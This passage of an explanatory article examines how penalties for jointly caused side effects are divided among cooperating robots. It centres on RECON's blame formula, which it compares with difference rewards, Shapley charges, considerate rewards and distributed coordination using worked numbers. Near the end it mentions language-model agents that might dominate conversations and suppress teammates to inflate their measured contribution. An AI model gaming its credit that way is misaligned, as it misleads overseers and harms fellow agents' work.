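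Piazza and colleagues warn that measuring power one agent at a time may miss the power of a coalition. Suppose two teammates could topple robot 1's heavy vase together but not alone. If both normally leave it standing, each has a power of 0, just as each had an others-off charge of 0. Averaging can also hide a single dangerous teammate. In a team of eleven, if one of an agent's ten teammates has a power of 10 and the other nine have none, the average is 1.

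Checking every coalition soon takes a lot of computation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, note that the number of possible threats grows exponentially with the size of the team. Each agent may or may not deviate, so ten teammates give 1,024 combinations. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) trains a "switcher" to choose which agent fails and when, concentrating on the states where a failure matters most. This could help with rare but serious failures like the explosion that SBPR struggled to learn about. The method has an equilibrium proof and improved final performance by up to 116.7% in a set of StarCraft battles. Like SBPR, it prepares a team for failures and doesn't penalise the team's effects on anything outside the task.

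Lost influence can also be measured for people whom the agents do not serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that moves boxes to help one simulated user while a bystander shares the grid. The paper measures a person's empowerment by how much that person's actions reveal about the state a few steps later. If four equally likely moves lead to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits, and if boxes keep the person in one place whatever they try, it is 0. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be under a reference assistant. This happened in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions.

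The reference assistant may, for example, act at random rather than be absent or do nothing. A random assistant also pushes boxes into people's way, so a trained one could score well against it and still leave the bystander worse off than with no assistant. Yang and colleagues do not include the bystander's loss in the assistant's reward, and only the assistant learns. If two assistants learned at once, each could reduce the options of the other's user, and the reference would have to specify the behaviour of both.

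## Warehouse robots that share one penalty

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Pulkit Rustagi and Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University study teams of agents that lose reward for damage they cause jointly, unlike the agents in the games above, which lost none for damaging their surroundings. One of their examples is a warehouse where robots carry shelves. A single robot with a large shelf can use a narrow corridor without getting in anyone's way, but several at once block it for the people who work there. Each robot has a good model of its own task, but none of the models covers the robots' joint effect on the corridor.

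Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors) at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025. The method divides one penalty for the whole team into a separate penalty for each robot.

### A central monitor and a blame resolver

Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task, ignoring the other robots. A central monitor then uses all these plans to calculate the joint penalty, a single number for the team's side effects. If the joint penalty exceeds a tolerance the designer set, a second central program, the blame resolver, splits the penalty among the robots. Each robot then plans again on its own, using its task reward and its new penalty.

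The split keeps the planning manageable. The joint penalty depends on what all the robots are doing, so a robot that used it directly would have to plan for all of them. If each of ten robots has 100 possible states, a joint plan has to cover $10^{20}$ combinations, while ten separate plans cover only 1,000 states in total.

To assign blame, RECON compares the current joint state $s$ with its "counterfactual neighbours", which are states that differ from $s$ only in features that the robots can change and that matter for the side effect, such as the sizes of the shelves they carry. For robot $i$, RECON considers only neighbours that the team could have reached from the starting state and that differ from $s$ only in features robot $i$ controls. For example, it compares a robot carrying a large shelf in the corridor with the same robot in the same place carrying a small shelf or none.

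Let $R_N(s)$ be the joint penalty in state $s$ and $R_N^*$ the highest joint penalty possible in any state. RECON first gives robot $i$ a score,

$$b_i(s)=\tfrac12\Big(R_N^*+\epsilon+\big[R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\big]\Big),$$

where $s'$ ranges over robot $i$'s reachable neighbours and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The square bracket is the amount of harm that robot $i$ could have removed. The robot's charge is its share of all the scores, multiplied by the joint penalty:

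$$B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s).$$

RECON's reference point is the least harm the robot could have achieved, rather than the harm that would have occurred if it had done nothing. Suppose a robot leaves a large shelf in the corridor and then stands idle beside it. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, its current penalty is 0 because its last action was the no-op. RECON still penalises the robot because it could have reached a state with no shelf there. The least-harm reference also suits cases like the car on the highway, where doing nothing is dangerous.

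### Who pays how much

Let the joint penalty and the maximum penalty both be 10, and ignore $\epsilon$. Robot 1 could have removed 6 units of the harm, and robot 2 could have removed none. Their scores are $\tfrac12(10+6)=8$ and $\tfrac12(10+0)=5$, so robot 1's share of the penalty is $10\times8/13\approx6.15$ and robot 2's is $10\times5/13\approx3.85$.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian want to assign a smaller share of the penalty to robots that are already doing their best. Robot 2 does get a smaller share, but it is still more than a third of a penalty that the robot could do nothing about. This happens because the term $R_N^*$ gives every robot half the maximum score, regardless of what it could have done. If the present state counts among a robot's options, its score lies between 5 and 10 here, so no robot's share can be more than twice another's.

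RECON divides the penalty even more evenly when the present harm is small. If the joint penalty is 1 and the maximum is still 10, RECON assigns 0.52 to a robot that could have removed all of the penalty and 0.48 to one that could have removed none of it.

The example of the two robots and the vase shows how this compares with the difference charge and the Shapley value. The vase is again worth 10, which is also the maximum penalty.

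| Case | Difference charge | Shapley charge | RECON charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy vase, both push | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Light vase, both push | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Light vase, only robot 1 pushes | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 6.67 and 3.33 |

RECON's penalties always add up to the total damage, so it neither double-counts threshold harm nor misses redundant harm. But in the last row, the idle robot receives a third of the penalty for a vase it didn't touch.

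In a large team, this can shift most of the penalty onto bystanders. Suppose two of 25 robots block the corridor, and either could clear it by leaving its shelf elsewhere. The other 23 are in other parts of the warehouse. The blockers have scores of 10 each and the bystanders 5 each, for a total of 135. Of the shared penalty of 10, each blocker receives 0.74 and each bystander 0.37, so the bystanders together receive 8.52.

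Subtracting these charges from the task reward would also bring back a problem that the Shapley value solves. If each robot earns 3 for pushing the light vase and both push, each ends up with $3-5=-2$. A robot that stops while the other continues gets $-3.33$, so neither has a reason to stop, although both would be better off if neither pushed. With the heavy vase and a reward of 6, both robots push, as they do under the Shapley charge, and the group again misses its best total.

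### Task first, side effects second

RECON ranks the two objectives rather than subtracting the charges from the task reward. A robot first finds the actions that are best for its task, then uses the penalty to choose among them. This ordering is "lexicographic", as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) had used the same ordering for a single agent.

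The ranking removes the need to choose a penalty weight. It also makes the uneven penalties less serious, because a robot only compares the penalties of its possible plans, and multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which is lower. In the example with 25 robots, a designer who picks the robots with the highest blame will still find the two in the corridor.

But no amount of harm can outweigh even a small loss on the task. If the corridor route takes 20 steps and the detour takes 21, the robot uses the corridor however many people are waiting. Designers can relax this rule by allowing slack, a limited loss of task reward. With a total slack of $\delta$ and a discount factor of $\gamma$, the robot may choose any action whose long-run task value is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best. At $\gamma=0.95$, a detour that loses 1 unit of task value requires a total slack of at least 20. In the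 RECON experiments, completing the task optimally came first, so some side effects remained even when every robot changed its plan.

Separate planning has another drawback. Each robot's penalty depends only on its own state, so the penalty for using a corridor is the same whether the corridor is crowded or empty. The blame is also based on the robots' original plans. If they all move to a second corridor, they may block that one instead, and their penalties don't account for this.

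Running the whole process again after each change would help, but it would take a lot of computation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead train a model to predict the penalty from a few features, which in the warehouse are the shelf's size, its stage of processing and whether the robot is in a corridor. The robots can then apply what they learn about one corridor to the others. In a further version, the training data also include the counterfactual neighbours.

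### Three simulations and two real robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in the warehouse and two other simulated settings, with five maps for each. In one, underwater robots collect chemical samples on a seabed and may damage coral if several carry samples close to it. In the other, robots make soup in a kitchen and should keep the food away from smelly rubbish bins. A fifth of the kitchen robots cleaned and the rest cooked.

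One test used 25 robots in each setting and varied the share that replanned with their new penalties from 10% to 100%, starting with the robots that had the most blame. RECON reduced side effects without changing many robots' plans. In later tests, half of the robots replanned, and RECON and both of its trained versions produced a lower joint penalty than the alternatives in all three settings, for teams of different sizes.

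With 100 robots, plain RECON's calculations took 4.0 minutes for the seabed, 12.4 for the warehouse and 205.1 for the kitchen. The difference reward took 2.9, 10.0 and 174.4 minutes, and the most elaborate version of RECON took 5.7, 19.0 and 288. Calculation time rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots. RECON runs before the robots start, so a slow calculation doesn't delay their work.

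The real trial used two small wheeled robots that made indoor deliveries on a map with marked spots. The layout made it impossible to avoid every spot. The table shows how often the robots were in a state that counted as a side effect.

| Method | Side-effect encounters | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Task only (naive) | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |
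| RECON, trained with counterfactual data | 10.33% | 5.33 |

RECON cut encounters by about three quarters, far more than variation between runs could explain. But the robots in this row used the trained version of RECON, while the difference reward had no such training. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the blame formula and how much from learning about states that the original plans never visited. The simulations are better evidence for the formula because plain RECON also did well there.

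Harm in the trial also did not require two robots. According to the project page of Rustagi and Saisubramanian, the penalty applied when either or both robots carried boxes over a marked spot. Even an others-off baseline, which misses the heavy vase completely, would have penalised a lone robot for carrying boxes over such a spot. The trial shows that real robots can carry out plans made with RECON, but it provides little evidence about harm that needs several robots at once.

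### A penalty that levels off

In all these experiments, the joint penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved. The reasoning was that ten robots already block a corridor, so an eleventh hardly makes it worse. For a feature value that $N$ robots share, the penalty is

$$\beta\log(\alpha N+1),$$

where $\beta$ sets how serious the side effect is and $\alpha$ how sharply it responds to extra robots. The monitor adds up these amounts over all the relevant features.

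The penalty's logarithmic shape fits poorly with the claim that robots are harmless alone. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and natural logarithms, one robot causes a penalty of $\ln2\approx0.69$ and ten cause $\ln11\approx2.40$, so the first robot accounts for 29% of the penalty for ten. The formula has no threshold below which the penalty is zero.

It also makes the difference charges add up to much less than the total. If one of the ten robots had stayed away, the penalty would have been $\ln10\approx2.30$, so each robot's difference charge is

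$$\ln11-\ln10\approx0.095.$$

Ten such charges come to 0.95, or about 40% of the joint penalty. The shortfall grows with the team:

| Robots | Joint penalty | Sum of difference charges | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 74% |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 25 | 3.26 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 100 | 4.62 | 1.00 | 22% |

Each extra robot adds less harm than the one before, so this is a milder form of redundant harm. RECON's formula divides the whole penalty among the robots, so their shares add up to the full amount at every team size.

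The results are consistent with the difference reward doing badly because its individual penalties were too small, but they do not establish that cause. Rustagi and Saisubramanian did not repeat the tests with a shared penalty of another shape. The shortfall is also modest for two robots, the number in the real trial. Most importantly, the size of a robot's penalty should hardly matter when the task comes first, because the robot will choose a less harmful route whenever its task allows, as long as doing so reduces its penalty.

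A better candidate is the version of the difference reward used for comparison, which subtracts the *highest* penalty among the robot's neighbours from the present one. A robot with a large shelf in the corridor is already causing the most harm it can from that spot, so its charge is 0. On the open floor its charge is also 0, because changing its shelf there would not affect the corridor. The charge therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either route, which would fit a result so close to the naive one. This too is a calculation from the printed formula, and no experiment has tested it. The usual difference reward, with the no-op as the default, might have done better.

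### Considerate agents

The "considerate reward" in the trial comes from an earlier approach, which Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed for a single learning agent. They argue that side effects matter mainly because they harm others, so the agent should care about what others can still achieve. Its reward becomes

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\sum_{i\ge2}\alpha_i\,\mathbb E[r_i],$$

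where $r_1$ is its own task reward, $r_i$ is the reward it believes agent $i$ receives, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_i$ set how much each agent counts.

In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. With $\alpha_1=1$ and a very low $\alpha_2$, the first agent kept the key and scored −24, while the second agent could not finish and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once $\alpha_2$ exceeded $1/90$, or about 0.011. When $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which lowered its own score by another 8 and raised the second's by 8.

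This reward needs no inaction baseline, because it counts the others' results directly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version for agents that act one after another. It lowers the reward when others end up worse off than in the starting state, but does not raise it when they end up better off.

An agent that cares a great deal about one person may restrain another. In the garden example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the considerate agent walks round. With a coefficient of 10, it shows clinginess again: it loses 50 by building a fence so that a third agent has to walk round as well. A trespass by the third agent would count as a loss of 200 in the considerate agent's reward, which outweighs the 50 lost on the fence.

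Only the considerate agent learns in this approach. The others follow fixed policies, which makes them part of the environment. If two considerate robots treated each other that way, they could still break the light vase together, as they could under the individual inaction baseline.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the reward for several robots by giving each one the joint penalty minus its own share of the blame. If two robots are equally to blame, each receives only half of the penalty. They suggest that this made small teams less cautious. That could explain why the considerate robots did about the same as naive ones, but not why they did worse, because naive robots are not cautious about side effects at all. The comparison is better evidence about this adaptation than about the original proposal.

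### Choosing actions together

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ranking of objectives, but its agents choose their actions jointly instead of dividing the penalty into individual shares. Nobody therefore has to decide whose inaction defines the baseline.

The designer supplies a graph that shows which small groups of agents can cause side effects together. The total penalty is the sum of the groups' penalties. At each step, every agent discards the actions that would set its task back too much and sends the remaining ones to its neighbours. One member of each group keeps a table of how good each combination of actions is. The agents then exchange messages to find the combination with the best total across all the groups.

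Their test problems contain clearer examples of threshold harm than RECON's. In one, robots push boxes over floors that become noisy only when neighbouring robots push at the same time, which incurs a penalty of 10. In the other, robots paint a building, and having two or more robots in a narrow corridor incurs a penalty of 5, or 10 if a person is nearby.

One comparison method divided each group's penalty equally among its members, who then learned separately. With six box-pushing robots, Choudhury and colleagues found that coordination removed about 60% of the side effects and the equal split removed about 50%. In their tests of different team sizes, six coordinating robots lost 2.6% of the task reward that the designers allowed them to lose, while six robots using the equal split lost 9.5% of it.

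This may be because an equal split doesn't get robots to take turns. If two robots want to cross a noisy floor, it gives each of them a penalty of 5 for pushing at the same time, so both have a reason to wait or go another way. Robots that coordinate can agree that one goes first, and then only the other loses time. RECON can't get robots to take turns either, because a robot's penalty doesn't depend on where the others are.

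The largest reduction was 90%, with seven robots, but they used 35.9% of the allowed loss, much more than the smaller teams did. They also worked on larger grids, so the result does not show that coordination improves as teams grow. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that such joint optimisation becomes intractable for large problems. RECON ran with 100 robots, which do not need to exchange messages while they work. For a small team that can communicate, coordination deals more directly with harm that takes several agents to cause.

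### Where the method applies

RECON can divide a penalty only if the monitor has a model of the side effects, which the designer either writes or learns from people's feedback. RECON therefore doesn't help with harm that nobody foresaw.

Choudhury and colleagues tested how well people's feedback could fill the gap. A program showed a simulated person combinations of states and actions, and learned to predict which ones the person would approve. In the box-pushing task, randomly chosen combinations worked almost as well as a perfect model of the harm once there were enough of them. Combinations from the robots' usual routes gave unsteady results because they gave the program little information about situations the robots rarely met. In the painting task, both ways of choosing combinations eventually halved the side effects. The tests all assumed that the feedback was never wrong.

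The central programs also need every robot's plan, and every robot has to accept the penalty it receives. These requirements are reasonable for a warehouse with one owner, but less so for delivery robots from rival firms. The firms may not want to share their plans, and each would prefer that the other's robots take the longer route.

The robots' tasks must also be independent, meaning that each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own actions. In the model, large shelves in a corridor get in people's way but never delay another robot. Because of this assumption, the model cannot show the clinginess that RECON's penalties could cause. An idle robot penalised 3.33 for another's broken vase would gain by locking the other robot up, but no robot in the model can affect another's movements. Rustagi and Saisubramanian hope to extend the method to tasks that depend on each other,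 where that incentive could matter.

Related work from 2025 and 2026 assigns credit within teams of language models, mostly for doing a task well rather than for avoiding side effects. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value and warns that an agent might dominate a conversation and suppress its teammates to increase its measured contribution. It adds that when agents differ in ability, fair shares depend on carefully choosing the baseline behaviour that stands in for a missing agent.

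*The Helpful Agent Problem* found that a penalty on harmful favours also made agents less helpful. The paper tested something closer to a monitor with a blame resolver. After each round, an automatic check reported errors that the agents' changes to shared software had caused for others. One version listed every file the agents had edited, while another used counterfactuals to identify the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such reports can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.
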